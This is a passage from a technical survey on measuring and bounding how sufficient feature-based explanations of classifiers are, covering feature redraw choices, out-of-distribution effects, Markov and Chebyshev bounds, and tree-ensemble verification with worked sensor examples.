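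Most explanations do better than this worst case. For any given choice of features to fix, the conditioned distance averaged over real inputs is at most twice the overall distance, so a model that fits well overall is also reliable for typical inputs. But people often want explanations for unusual inputs, where the fixed values are rare. A search for the explanation with the highest SDP also tends to pick one whose SDP the model overstates. Drawing fresh samples corrects overestimates caused by chance, but not those caused by the model, because the fresh samples come from the same model.

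### What "redraw the rest" can mean

Even with perfect knowledge of the data, one has to choose how to redraw the unfixed features. Consider a classifier that issues a skid warning based on two readings: a rain gauge says whether it rained overnight, and a road sensor says whether the road is wet. The readings have these probabilities:

| | Road wet | Road dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.19 | 0.01 |
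| No rain | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The classifier ignores the gauge and issues a warning whenever the road is wet. Today it rained, the road is wet and there is a warning. If the explanation is "because it rained", the SDP is the probability that the redrawn road reading is "wet":

| How to redraw the road reading | SDP |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: always "dry" | 0 |
| Marginal: "wet" as often as on all days | 0.20 |
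| Uniform: both values equally likely | 0.50 |
| Conditional: "wet" as often as on rainy days | 0.95 |

All four are in use. Image methods often replace hidden pixels with a fixed baseline such as black. Subercaseaux and colleagues use uniformly random values in their theory of linear classifiers. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) draws the unfixed features from a reference distribution, independently of the fixed ones, as in marginal redraws.

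When several features are unfixed, marginal redraws can either draw each one separately or copy all of them from one randomly chosen record. Copying preserves the dependencies among the unfixed features but still ignores how they depend on the fixed ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) suggests that copying may be more common because its independence assumption is milder.

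Some researchers describe the redraw as an intervention, but this word has more than one meaning. It can mean changing the numbers that enter the classifier, for instance by setting the gauge reading in the computer to "rain". This doesn't change the road, so the SDP is 0.20, the same as with marginal redraws. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains this equivalence. An intervention can also mean changing the world. If rain wets the road, making it rain would give an SDP of 0.95. But if the classifier used only the gauge and the explanation were "because the road is wet", the intervention would be to hose down the road, which would not put water in the gauge. The SDP would then be 0.20 for the intervention and 0.95 for conditional redraws. Interventions on the world therefore require a causal graph of the features, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition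 of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the word in yet another way in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. Their "stochastic intervention" draws whole inputs from the data that satisfy a condition and feeds them to the classifier. With the condition "it rained", this amounts to a conditional redraw and gives 0.95. They multiply this by the probability that the output changes when the condition fails, which is 0.79/0.80 here. "It rained" would score 0.94 on their combined measure of sufficiency and necessity, although the classifier never uses the gauge.

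### Should an ignored feature count as sufficient?

Much of the debate about how to redraw features concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by measuring how the average prediction changes as more of them are fixed. Like the SDP, Shapley values depend on a rule for redrawing the features that aren't fixed, so the same arguments apply to both.

The main objection to conditional redraws is that they attribute to the rain gauge something the classifier does not use. An engineer who read that rain was 95% sufficient for the warning might replace the gauge and see no change. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* argues that conditional averaging equates correlation with causation.

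This can also be an advantage. Suppose a lender's model ignores race but uses postcodes that closely track it. Conditional redraws could show that race is nearly sufficient for a refusal, which someone checking for discrimination would want to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate about "indirect influence" and says some researchers want explanations to include it.

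Marginal redraws do isolate what the classifier uses, but they test it on unusual inputs. With the gauge fixed at "rain", they make the road dry 80% of the time, although the road is dry on only 5% of rainy days. If it were never dry on rainy days, the classifier's answer for that combination would affect no real decision, yet it would still carry 80% of the weight in the SDP. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports earlier work showing that baseline and marginal methods overemphasize the model's algebraic structure at the expense of the data's statistical structure.

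*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an image example of each failure. In the first, an explanation fixes a cat-shaped region of a completely black image. If every other pixel is random noise, a black cat appears and the classifier detects it, although the original image contained no cat. In the second, a classifier recognizes ships only by the water around them. A generative model that has learned that ships are always on water paints the water back in, so the ship's pixels seem sufficient and the classifier's reliance on water stays hidden.

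The problem in the ship example can occur even when the feature model is correct. If ships really are always on water, the true conditional distribution also fills in the water. The SDP is then correct for real images, but it doesn't show that the classifier recognizes ships. If ships are always on water only in the training photographs, the model is wrong for new photographs, and so is the SDP.

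Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between conditional and marginal redraws depends on the application. They give one example from credit risk and one from biological discovery, and a different kind of redraw works better in each. By this reasoning, conditional redraws are right for the claim that real cases with these features nearly always get the same decision, but wrong for the claim that the classifier relies on these features. Reporting the SDP under both kinds of redraw helps separate the two claims. An SDP of 0.95 with conditional redraws and 0.20 with marginal ones indicates that the explanation is sufficient mainly because its features are correlated with the others.

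### Experiments with unrealistic inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a classifier's output on inputs unlike its training data depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights. For example, a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words has never seen the special "mask" symbol in training for that task. If someone replaces a word with this symbol, the model's answer reflects little that it has learned about sentiment. They accept that replacing the word caused the change in output, but object that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

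To measure the problem, they trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two text classification tasks. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five different ways and recorded the loss of accuracy. Hiding words from the model's attention or replacing them with the mask symbol reduced accuracy the least. Averaging over replacement words from a language model often lost over 10 points more accuracy than the best method.

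Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual an input is, so this does not necessarily count against realistic redraws. If a plausible redraw turns "a great film" into "a dull film", the classifier should change its answer, but the test counts the change as an error. The SDP is meant to measure such changes.

Their remedy is to train the classifier on inputs with missing words as well as complete ones. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but raised it by up to 22.9 points when words were missing. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they used random search to find a few words that would preserve the model's confidence. When only those words remained, ordinary models' confidence in the original answer rose by 1.5 points on average, while the retrained models' confidence fell by 15.4 points. Much of the explanations' apparent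 sufficiency had therefore come from the way ordinary models react to unfamiliar inputs. Only someone who can retrain the classifier can use this remedy, and the explanation then describes the retrained version.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) show in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can deliberately exploit unfamiliar inputs. They built a classifier that labels criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that the explanation methods LIME and SHAP create. The combined classifier uses race when the detector considers a record real, and otherwise uses a made-up feature unrelated to race.

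On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant. In the version built to fool SHAP, SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. On real records, the two versions still agreed with the race-only classifier 100% and 91% of the time, respectively.

An SDP based on such redraws would be just as misleading. If race and the made-up feature lead to the same decision for a defendant, and the detector recognizes every artificial record, then fixing the made-up feature gives an SDP of 1 and fixing race gives a lower one. But for real defendants, fixing race alone would be enough to determine the decision.

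Realistic redraws are a defence because a detector finds them hard to tell from real records. If half of the records are real and half come from the model, no detector can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. At a distance of 0.08, the limit is 54%. A learned feature model with visible defects would still be open to attack.

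### Matching the correlations is not enough

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how often simple redraws fall outside the range of realistic data. The study added random noise to every feature instead of fixing some and redrawing the rest, and it compared independent noise with noise that has the same correlations as the data. For cell measurements from a breast cancer dataset, it counted a record as unusual if it was farther from its nearest neighbours in the training data than 90% of real records were.

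| Features | Correlation | Unusual with independent noise | Unusual with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius and perimeter | 0.998 | 66.4% | 11.7% |
| Mean radius and texture | 0.31 | 7.5% | 7.3% |

The choice matters a great deal for strongly related features and hardly at all for weakly related ones. A realistic model also needs more than correlations. When noise was added to five numerical features of the "adult" census data, 72.9% of the records were physically impossible with independent noise and 73.2% with correlated noise. Most of the errors were negative capital gains or losses. Both values are zero for most people, so noise that is symmetric around zero makes at least one of them negative about three quarters of the time. Copying whole records from similar people produced no such errors.

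The classifier's probabilities can also be wrong. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) finds that common neural classifiers for tables and images are badly calibrated on the altered inputs used for explanations, so their predicted probabilities do not match how often the classes occur. Its method, ReCalX, corrects the probabilities for those inputs. Bad calibration directly distorts the expected prediction and the expected log-odds, but it affects the SDP only if it moves a score across the threshold.

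### Checking the feature model

One useful check is the held-out conditional likelihood. For records that the model did not see in training, one computes

log Pr(m | z) = log Pr(zm) − log Pr(z)

using the features that the explanation fixes, and averages the results. A probabilistic circuit needs only two upward passes per record. This is more relevant than the likelihood of whole records because it scores only the part that the model has to redraw. It can show which of two models is better, but not whether the better one is good enough, since nobody knows the score that the true distribution would get.

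A more direct check is to test only the predicted decisions. For each held-out record, we fix the same features at that record's own values and use the model to estimate the probability of a positive decision. We then run the classifier on the actual records. Among 1,000 records with an estimated probability of about 0.95, about 950 should get a positive decision. If only 880 do, the model overstates the probability by about 0.07 on average. But these records can have many different fixed values, so a large error for one rare combination can go unnoticed.

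The detector from the attack can also test the feature model. One redraws the unfixed features of held-out records and trains the detector to tell the redrawn records from the originals. If the detector is right 90% of the time on new examples, the conditioned distance averages at least 0.8. If it does no better than chance, the model may be good, or the detector may be weak. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) instead uses statistical distances between altered and original sequences. These compare whole distributions, so they can miss an error that affects only a rare explanation.

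### Comparing with real records

One can avoid the feature model by finding real records that share the fixed values and counting how many get the same decision. This works well for short explanations. The "adult" dataset has about 49,000 records, so a two-feature explanation whose fixed values have a probability of one in 48 has about 1,000 matches. At an SDP of 0.95, the standard error of the estimate is 0.007.

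The number of matching images falls quickly as explanations get longer. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* reports an explanation of a handwritten 4 that 13 images share, all of them 4s. Even if a classifier labelled all 13 correctly, the 95% lower limit on the SDP would be only 0.79. For more complex images, an explanation large enough to indicate the class will probably match no other image in the dataset. The check therefore has the least data for rare explanations, where the feature model is also least reliable.

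Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, apply the same idea to molecules, proteins and text, where one input can be part of a larger one. They measure sufficiency from the real records that contain the explanation. Even the whole input may not be sufficient, because a positive review that reads "great" is also part of "not great". Nine of the ten datasets they examined contained inputs that also occur inside a larger input with a different label.

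For one protein in the PROTEINS dataset, no explanation can have a sufficiency above 58%, because 42% of all records contain that entire protein and have the other label. A better feature model cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the real records. The problem does not arise for tables or images of a fixed size, because fixing every feature leaves only the original input.

### Repeating the estimate with other models

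If there are too few matches, one can estimate the SDP under several feature models, such as circuits trained on different samples of the data, or a circuit and a diffusion model. Ignoring sampling error, if two models give 0.95 and 0.80, at least one is wrong by 0.075 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because models trained on the same photographs may all have learned that ships are always on water.

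*Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) calculates one part of this uncertainty without training many models. It treats the parameters of a Bayesian network as uncertain and computes the resulting variance in a probability the network gives. This takes polynomial time if the network's structure is close enough to a tree. Credal networks, an older approach, instead give upper and lower limits on the probability, but computing those limits is NP-hard even for networks this close to a tree.

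The new method shows which parameters contribute most to the uncertainty, and therefore where more data would help. It does not yet work for probabilistic circuits, and it computes the variance of a single network probability, not of an SDP. It also assumes that the network's structure is correct. If two sensors share a power supply and the network treats them as independent, the calculated variance can be tiny even though the probability is wrong.

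## How do expected log-odds give a lower bound?

Sampling estimates the SDP with a margin of error. For some classifiers, one can instead use the average log-odds over all completions to compute a lower bound on the SDP under the feature model, without drawing any completions. Suppose the classifier decides "positive" at log-odds of 0 or more, no completion has log-odds above 2, and the average is 1.5. If a quarter or more of the completions had log-odds below 0, the average would be below 1.5 even if all the others were at 2. So fewer than a quarter are below 0, and the SDP is above 0.75.

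Wang and colleagues state this argument as a theorem. For a positive decision,

SDP(z) ≥ (expected score − T) / (U(z) − T)

where U(z) is an upper limit, a number that no completion's score exceeds. The score can be the predicted probability or the log-odds, as long as the expected score, T and U(z) are all on the same scale. With log-odds, the right-hand side is the log-odds bound.

### The proof

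The theorem follows from Markov's inequality, a basic result about quantities that are never negative. If X is such a quantity and a is a positive number, then

Pr(X ≥ a) ≤ (average of X) / a

Yan and Cain (2020), in *Probability Bounds*, explain the result by finding the smallest possible average for a given Pr(X ≥ a). They lower every value that is at least a to exactly a, and every smaller value to 0. The average is then a × Pr(X ≥ a), so the original average is at least this large.

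Log-odds can be negative, and the aim here is to limit how often the score is low, whereas Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity is high. Measuring how far each score falls short of U(z) solves both problems:

1. Define the shortfall of a completion as U(z) − score. It is never negative, because no completion scores above U(z).
2. The average shortfall is U(z) − expected score.
3. The decision flips when the score is below T, which means that the shortfall is greater than U(z) − T.
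4. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a flip is at most (U(z) − expected score) / (U(z) − T).
5. The SDP is 1 minus the probability of a flip, which gives the theorem.

UC Berkeley's *DIS 12B* (2026), an exercise sheet for a probability course, uses the same trick. Given a variable that has a mean of 2 and never exceeds 10, students must show that the probability of it being 1 or less is at most 8/9. The variable's shortfall from 10 averages 8, and it has to be at least 9 for the variable to be 1 or less.

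Wang and colleagues state the theorem with ">" instead of "≥". The strict version is correct whenever some completion flips the decision, but it fails if every completion scores exactly U(z). For example, if an explanation fixes all the features, the original input is the only completion, and if U(z) equals its score, both sides are 1. U(z) must also be above T, since otherwise the formula divides by zero.

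### What "tight" means

Wang and colleagues call the bound tight if U(z) is tight. They mean that nobody could prove a higher bound from the expected score, T and U(z) alone, because some distribution of scores has the same average and upper limit and an SDP barely above the bound. This does not imply that the bound is usually close to the SDP.

To build such a distribution, they put a little more than the minimum probability on the score U(z) and the rest on a score just below T. For example, let the expected prediction be 0.599, the upper limit 0.806 and the threshold 0.55, which makes the bound 0.191. If 19.2% of the completions score 0.806 and the others score 0.5497, the average is still 0.599, and the SDP is only 0.192. Moving the lower score closer to 0.55 brings the SDP as close to the bound as one likes. (Their appendix gives the condition for this construction as an expected score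 below T, but it works only for an expected score above T.)

In lecture slides, Tate (2026) likewise calls Markov's inequality the best possible bound when only the average is known, but says it is often not good enough. A lower limit on the scores does not help either, unless it reaches the threshold T, because in the worst case all the failing completions score just below T.

### Negative decisions

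For a negative decision, the danger is a score that is too high. One therefore needs a lower limit L(z), a number that no completion's score falls below, and applies Markov's inequality to score − L(z). The result is

SDP(z) ≥ (T − expected score) / (T − L(z))

Suppose all four sensors of the intrusion detector read −, and the explanation fixes S3 and S4. The expected log-odds are −1.043, the lowest possible score is −1.426, and the threshold is 0.201. The log-odds bound is therefore 1.244/1.627, or 0.765, and the bound on the probability scale is 0.802. The true SDP is 1, because S1 and S2 are too weak to bring the score up to the threshold.

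The two versions can also be used together. When the decision is positive but the expected score is below T, the lower bound is negative and therefore useless, but Markov's inequality gives an upper bound on the SDP of (expected score − L(z)) / (T − L(z)). For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the lower limit is 0 and the expected prediction is 0.3, the SDP is at most 0.6.

### The four sensors

When all four sensors read +, the decision is positive. Whichever two readings the explanation fixes, the highest-scoring completion is the original input itself, with a predicted probability of 0.806 and log-odds of 1.426. The upper limit is therefore the same for both explanations:

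| | S1 and S2 fixed | S3 and S4 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction | 0.599 | 0.736 |
| Bound from the expected prediction | 0.191 | 0.725 |
| Expected log-odds | 0.454 | 1.043 |
| Log-odds bound | 0.207 | 0.688 |
| True SDP | 0.530 | 1 |

For S1 and S2, the log-odds bound is (0.454 − 0.201) / (1.426 − 0.201) = 0.207. Both bounds rank the explanations correctly but are far below the true values. The readings of S3 and S4 are strictly sufficient, but the averages alone do not guarantee an SDP above 0.725.

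To see where the loss comes from, one can write the bound as an average over completions. Each completion gets a credit of (score − T) / (U(z) − T), which is 1 at the upper limit, 0 at the threshold and negative below it. The SDP is also an average of credits, but it gives 1 to every completion that keeps the decision and 0 to every other. No completion gets more credit in the bound than in the SDP, which is another way to prove the theorem. With S1 and S2 fixed, the credits are:

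| S3 | S4 | Probability | Credit in the SDP | Credit on the log-odds scale | Credit on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.290 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| + | − | 0.230 | 0 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| − | + | 0.240 | 1 | 0.338 | 0.387 |
| − | − | 0.240 | 0 | −0.672 | −0.784 |
| Average | | | 0.530 | 0.207 | 0.191 |

Most of the loss comes from the third and last completions. The third keeps the decision but gets only about a third of a point, because its score is closer to the threshold than to the upper limit. The last flips the decision by a wide margin and gets a large penalty, although it would count the same in the SDP if it flipped the decision only narrowly.

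### How high the average has to be

Many classifiers have a threshold of 0.5 on the probability scale, and 1 is always a valid upper limit there. The bound then simplifies to

SDP(z) ≥ 2 × expected prediction − 1

Certifying an SDP of 0.95 requires an expected prediction of 0.975, and certifying 0.99 requires 0.995. These values are hard to reach for a classifier that is rarely certain. If every completion scores 0.9, the SDP is 1 but this bound is only 0.8.

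Replacing 1 with the true maximum of 0.9 would raise the bound to 1, so a tight upper limit can matter as much as a high average. In the intrusion detector, using 1 instead of 0.806 would lower the bound for S3 and S4 from 0.725 to 0.413.

The bound falls to zero when the expected score drops to the threshold, however high the SDP is. Suppose 90% of the completions score 0.51 and the other 10% score 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision stays positive with probability 0.9, but the expected score is 0.46, so the bound is negative. This can easily happen with a classifier whose correct decisions are mostly close to the threshold.

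### Which scale is better?

In the sensor example, the log-odds scale gives the better bound for S1 and S2, and the probability scale does for S3 and S4. With a threshold of 0.5 or more, completions between the threshold and the upper limit get more credit on the probability scale, because the sigmoid function gets flatter as it rises above the threshold. The probability scale is therefore at least as good when no completion flips the decision, as with S3 and S4.

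For the same reason, scores moderately below the threshold get a larger penalty on the probability scale, which weakens the expected-prediction bound for S1 and S2. But this penalty is limited because a probability cannot fall below 0, while log-odds can be arbitrarily negative. A few completions that flip the decision with very high confidence can therefore greatly loosen the log-odds bound. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, 95% of completions have log-odds of 2, and 5% have log-odds of −10. The log-odds bound is then 0.70, while the expected-prediction bound is 0.88.

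Both figures are proved lower bounds, so someone who can compute both may report the larger. But for a classifier that adds up log-odds and then applies the sigmoid, usually only the expected log-odds can be computed. Replacing the expected prediction in the formula with the sigmoid of the expected log-odds does not give a proved bound.

### Averaging an ensemble of trees

Wang and colleagues apply the log-odds bound to ensembles of decision trees. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the classifier sums the weights of those leaves to get the log-odds. One can therefore average each tree's leaf weight separately.

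Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, give the formula for one tree, which they developed to make predictions when some features are missing:

Expected output of a tree = Σ (weight of leaf) × Pr(path to leaf, z) / Pr(z)

The sum runs over the leaves of the tree. The path to a leaf is the set of feature values that lead to it, and Pr(path to leaf, z) is the probability that an input has both those values and the fixed ones. This probability is zero for leaves whose path contradicts a fixed feature. For every other leaf, a probabilistic circuit computes it with one upward pass. The forest that Wang and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 297 leaves across six trees, so computing the expected log-odds of an explanation takes at most 298 passes, including the one for Pr(z). Computing them by listing the completions of a 30-pixel explanation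 would mean going through 2^754 images.

For example, suppose S1 and S2 are again fixed at +, but the classifier is now an ensemble of two trees with a log-odds threshold of 0. Tree A tests only S3. Tree B tests S3 and, if S3 reads −, also tests S4.

| S3 | S4 | Probability | Tree A | Tree B | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | either | 0.520 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| − | + | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
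| − | − | 0.240 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Tree A has an average of 0.520 × 1.2 + 0.480 × 0.2 = 0.720, and tree B has an average of 0.276. The expected log-odds are their sum, 0.996.

For the upper limit, Wang and colleagues take the highest-weighted leaf in each tree whose path agrees with the explanation, and add up the weights. In the example, this gives 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. But no completion can score 2.1, because the leaf in tree A requires S3 to read + and the one in tree B requires it to read −. The true maximum is 1.5. The log-odds bound is 0.996/2.1 = 0.474 with the loose limit and 0.996/1.5 = 0.664 with the true maximum, compared with an SDP of 0.760.

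These calculations are exact, so choosing the best of many explanations does not inflate the bound by chance, as it does with sampled estimates. However, the explanation with the highest expected score may not have the highest bound if the upper limit U(z) depends on the explanation. For example, with a threshold of 0, expected log-odds of 1.5 and an upper limit of 3 give a bound of 0.5, while expected log-odds of 1.2 and an upper limit of 1.5 give 0.8. Wang and colleagues say that maximizing the expected prediction also maximizes a lower bound on the SDP. This is true if the upper limit is the same for every explanation, such as 1 on the probability scale.

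### Finding a better upper limit

Researchers who verify tree ensembles have worked on the same maximization problem, usually to prove that no small change to an input can flip the decision. They can prove this by showing that the highest score in a small region around the input stays below the threshold. The region could instead be the set of completions of an explanation.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes each leaf by its "box", the range of values each feature can take for an input to reach that leaf. A combination of leaves, one from each tree, is possible only if all their boxes share a point. If every two boxes overlap, then all of them share a point, so it is enough to check the leaves in pairs. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) still builds on combinations of leaves and their boxes.

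Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, but stopping the search early still gives a valid upper bound. Chen, Zhang and colleagues merge two or more trees into one larger tree, whose leaves are the possible combinations of the original leaves. The sum of the highest leaf values from each merged tree is an upper bound that never gets looser as merging continues. In the two-tree example, a single merge removes the impossible combination and leaves 1.5 as the maximum.

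*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) reaches good limits faster with a search program called Veritas, which builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, the program adds the weights of the chosen leaves to the highest compatible leaf weight in each remaining tree. No completion of the combination can exceed this total, so the highest total among the unfinished combinations is a valid upper limit at any moment. The program always extends the combination with the highest total.

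On the example, Veritas would start with the loose limit of 2.1. Choosing the leaf in tree A with weight 1.2 fixes S3 at +, so the best compatible leaf in tree B has weight 0.3 and the total is 1.5. Choosing the other leaf in tree A gives 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The limit then drops to 1.5, and the search finishes when it adds the leaf from tree B.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging method on 2,160 randomly generated problems from each of four datasets. Each problem restricted the features to certain ranges, much as an explanation restricts them to certain values. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees, and each method had 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory. Veritas gave a tighter upper limit in every case and found the exact maximum three to five times as often.

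When Veritas did not find the maximum, the highest-scoring input it found still showed how loose the upper limit could be. That input scored at least half of the limit in more than 95% of cases on three datasets, and in 69% on the fourth. In those cases the limit is at most twice the true maximum, so with a threshold of 0 the log-odds bound is at least half of what the exact maximum would give.

Wang and colleagues' six-tree forest is much smaller than any of these ensembles, so they could probably have computed an exact upper limit. The maximum has to be found only once for each explanation being certified. For a search over many thousands of candidates, the quick sum of the best leaves may be more practical.

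### When the lowest score settles the matter

The same methods can find the minimum score by searching for the lowest leaves instead of the highest. If the lowest-scoring completion reaches T, no completion flips a positive decision, so the SDP is exactly 1 regardless of the averages or the feature model.

The lower limit need not be exact. A quick test is to take the lowest leaf in each tree that is consistent with the explanation and add these leaves up. If the sum is at least T, the explanation is strictly sufficient. If not, the leaves may contradict one another, and a search can look for a higher limit, stopping once it reaches T. In the intrusion detector, the lowest score proves that the SDP is 1 for S3 and S4, while the expected log-odds could prove only that it is at least 0.688. The exact algorithm of Chen and colleagues uses the same test to resolve whole branches of its search.

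A general-purpose logic solver can also answer the question for tree ensembles. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses one on a model that predicts whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The model has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves but only four features. Given the ensemble as a logical expression and a property that should always hold, the solver either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists anywhere in the permitted range.

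To test an explanation, one would fix its features in the expression and have the solver look for a completion that scores below T. If there is none, the SDP is 1. Otherwise, it could be 0.9999 or 0.2, depending on how probable such completions are, and a lower bound from averages is useful in these cases.

### Using the variance

Two sets of completions can have the same average score and very different risks of a flip. If the scores lie close to the average, few of them can reach the threshold from above. In 2012, Arthur Choi, Xue and Darwiche used this idea to bound the SDP in Bayesian networks, with a result known as the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. If d is the expected score minus T, and d is positive, then

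SDP(z) ≥ d² / (variance + d²)

The proof again uses Markov's inequality, this time on a square. If the score is below T, then it is more than d below its average. Adding any positive number c to this distance and squaring gives more than (d + c)². The average of the squared quantity over all completions is variance + c², so the probability of a flip is at most

(variance + c²) / (d + c)²

This upper bound holds for every c, so we can minimize it by choosing c = variance/d. The minimum is variance / (variance + d²), and subtracting it from 1 gives the lower bound.

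This bound does not need an upper limit U(z), which is an advantage when the best available limit is loose. In the sensor example, the results on the log-odds scale are:

| | S1 and S2 fixed | S3 and S4 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| d (expected log-odds − T) | 0.254 | 0.843 |
| Variance of the log-odds | 0.575 | 0.081 |
| Chebyshev bound | 0.101 | 0.898 |
| Log-odds bound | 0.207 | 0.688 |
| True SDP | 0.530 | 1 |

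For S1 and S2, the scores are widely spread and the average is only slightly above the threshold, so the variance bound is the weaker of the two. For S3 and S4, the scores vary little because the unfixed sensors are weak, and the variance bound is much stronger. In general, it beats the log-odds bound when the variance is smaller than

(expected log-odds − T) × (U(z) − expected log-odds)

In the two-tree example, the variance is 0.478, and this product is 0.502 when computed with the exact upper limit. The Chebyshev bound is therefore slightly better, at 0.675 against 0.664. Both bounds are proven, so one can again report the larger.

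Certifying a high SDP is still difficult. Certifying 0.95 requires an expected score 4.4 standard deviations above the threshold, and certifying 0.99 requires almost 10. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 1.6 standard deviations would be enough for an SDP of 0.95. In an example from Yan and Cain, exam scores had a mean of 82.2 out of 120 and a standard deviation of 18.5. Markov's inequality shows that at most 82% of students scored 100 or more, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality lowers this bound to 52%, but the actual share was 11%.

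Chen and colleagues describe the 2012 bound as "potentially weak" and found that computing it was not always faster than computing the exact SDP with their own algorithm. On a network with 24 unfixed variables, the bound took 0.18 seconds and the exact SDP took 0.51, but on a network with 20, the bound took 0.86 seconds and the exact SDP took 0.18. On the chess network, with 30 unfixed features, the program for the bound ran out of memory because it has to process the variables in an order poorly suited to that network.

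### Computing the variance exactly

The variance of the log-odds is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For the sensors S1 and S2, the average square is 0.781 and the average log-odds is 0.454, whose square is 0.206, so the variance is 0.575. With many unfixed features, the hard part is averaging the squares without listing the completions.

In 2019, Khosravi and colleagues showed how to do this when both the classifier and the feature model are circuits. The classifier's circuit computes log-odds, or any other numerical prediction, before the sigmoid. For any input, each sum node in this circuit has at most one active child. Its product nodes add their children's outputs instead of multiplying them.

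The two circuits must also split the features into the same groups at every level. For example, if the classifier's circuit separates S1 and S2 from S3 and S4, the feature model has to do so too. The algorithm can then work through matching pairs of nodes from the leaves upward. At a pair of product nodes, the score is a sum of a left part A and a right part B, which are independent within that branch of the feature model. The average square is therefore

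average of (A + B)² = average of A² + 2 × (average of A) × (average of B) + average of B²

Every term on the right concerns a smaller group of features, so the algorithm has already computed it. At sum nodes, the algorithm takes weighted averages of the children's results. The running time is at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' connection counts. The method extends to averages of cubes and higher powers.

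Khosravi and colleagues also prove that computing even the average is #P-hard if the circuits split the features differently. If the classifier applies a sigmoid, they show that computing the expected prediction is NP-hard even when the splits match. The exact variance is therefore available on the log-odds scale but generally not on the probability scale.

They demonstrate the method on a model of yearly health insurance costs in the United States. For female smokers with one child, the predicted cost averages $30,974 in the southeast, with a standard deviation of $11,229. In the southwest, the average is $27,250 and the standard deviation is $7,717. Suppose an insurer flags everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000. The Chebyshev lower bound on the probability that someone with these four features is flagged is 0.49 in the southeast and 0.47 in the southwest. The southwest average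 is much closer to the threshold, but the smaller standard deviation keeps the bound nearly as high. Only four records in the data matched the southeast description and three matched the southwest one, so counting real people would have given very little information.

A tree ensemble does not need matching circuits. Squaring the sum of the trees gives a product for every pair of leaves. The average of each product is the two leaf weights multiplied by the probability that a completion reaches both leaves, which the feature circuit can compute with one upward pass. The forest with 297 leaves has at most about 44,000 pairs. This takes far more computation than the expected log-odds alone, but it is still manageable for an explanation already selected.

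### When the average itself has to be sampled

The methods above can compute the expected log-odds exactly because the score is a sum of simple parts. Most neural networks apply many layers of nonlinear functions, so their average output is not a sum of separately computable averages. Khosravi and colleagues note that the expected output of an arbitrary classifier under an arbitrary feature model is intractable.

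We can estimate the expected log-odds by sampling completions and averaging their scores, but the same samples also give a direct estimate of the SDP, which is the fraction of them that leave the decision unchanged. Using the bound instead would add its slack to the sampling error without reducing the computation.

Estimating the bound by sampling would require more draws than estimating the SDP itself to the same precision. Suppose the log-odds lie between −10 and 10, the threshold is 0, and the upper limit is 10. Estimating the bound to within ±0.01 then means estimating the average log-odds to within ±0.1. Because the log-odds have a range of 20, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 73,800 draws at 95% confidence, compared with about 18,400 for estimating the SDP to within ±0.01. For a neural network, one would also have to find a valid upper limit on the log-odds, which is itself a hard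 verification problem.

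## When does a first-order approximation spoil the bound?

The lower bound on the SDP can use either the expected prediction or the expected log-odds. For tree ensembles and logistic circuits (classifiers built as circuits), efficient exact algorithms exist for the expected log-odds but not for the expected prediction, because the prediction applies a nonlinear sigmoid to the log-odds.

The expected prediction still has advantages. It is a probability, which most people find easier to read than log-odds, and it can't exceed 1, whereas an upper limit on the log-odds takes some work to find. These advantages might lead someone to compute the expected log-odds exactly and then convert them into a probability.

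Khosravi and colleagues derive this shortcut from a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point α by a polynomial. If σ is the sigmoid and σ⁽ᵏ⁾ its k-th derivative, their approximation of order d is

Expected prediction ≈ Σ σ⁽ᵏ⁾(α)/k! · (average of (log-odds − α)ᵏ)

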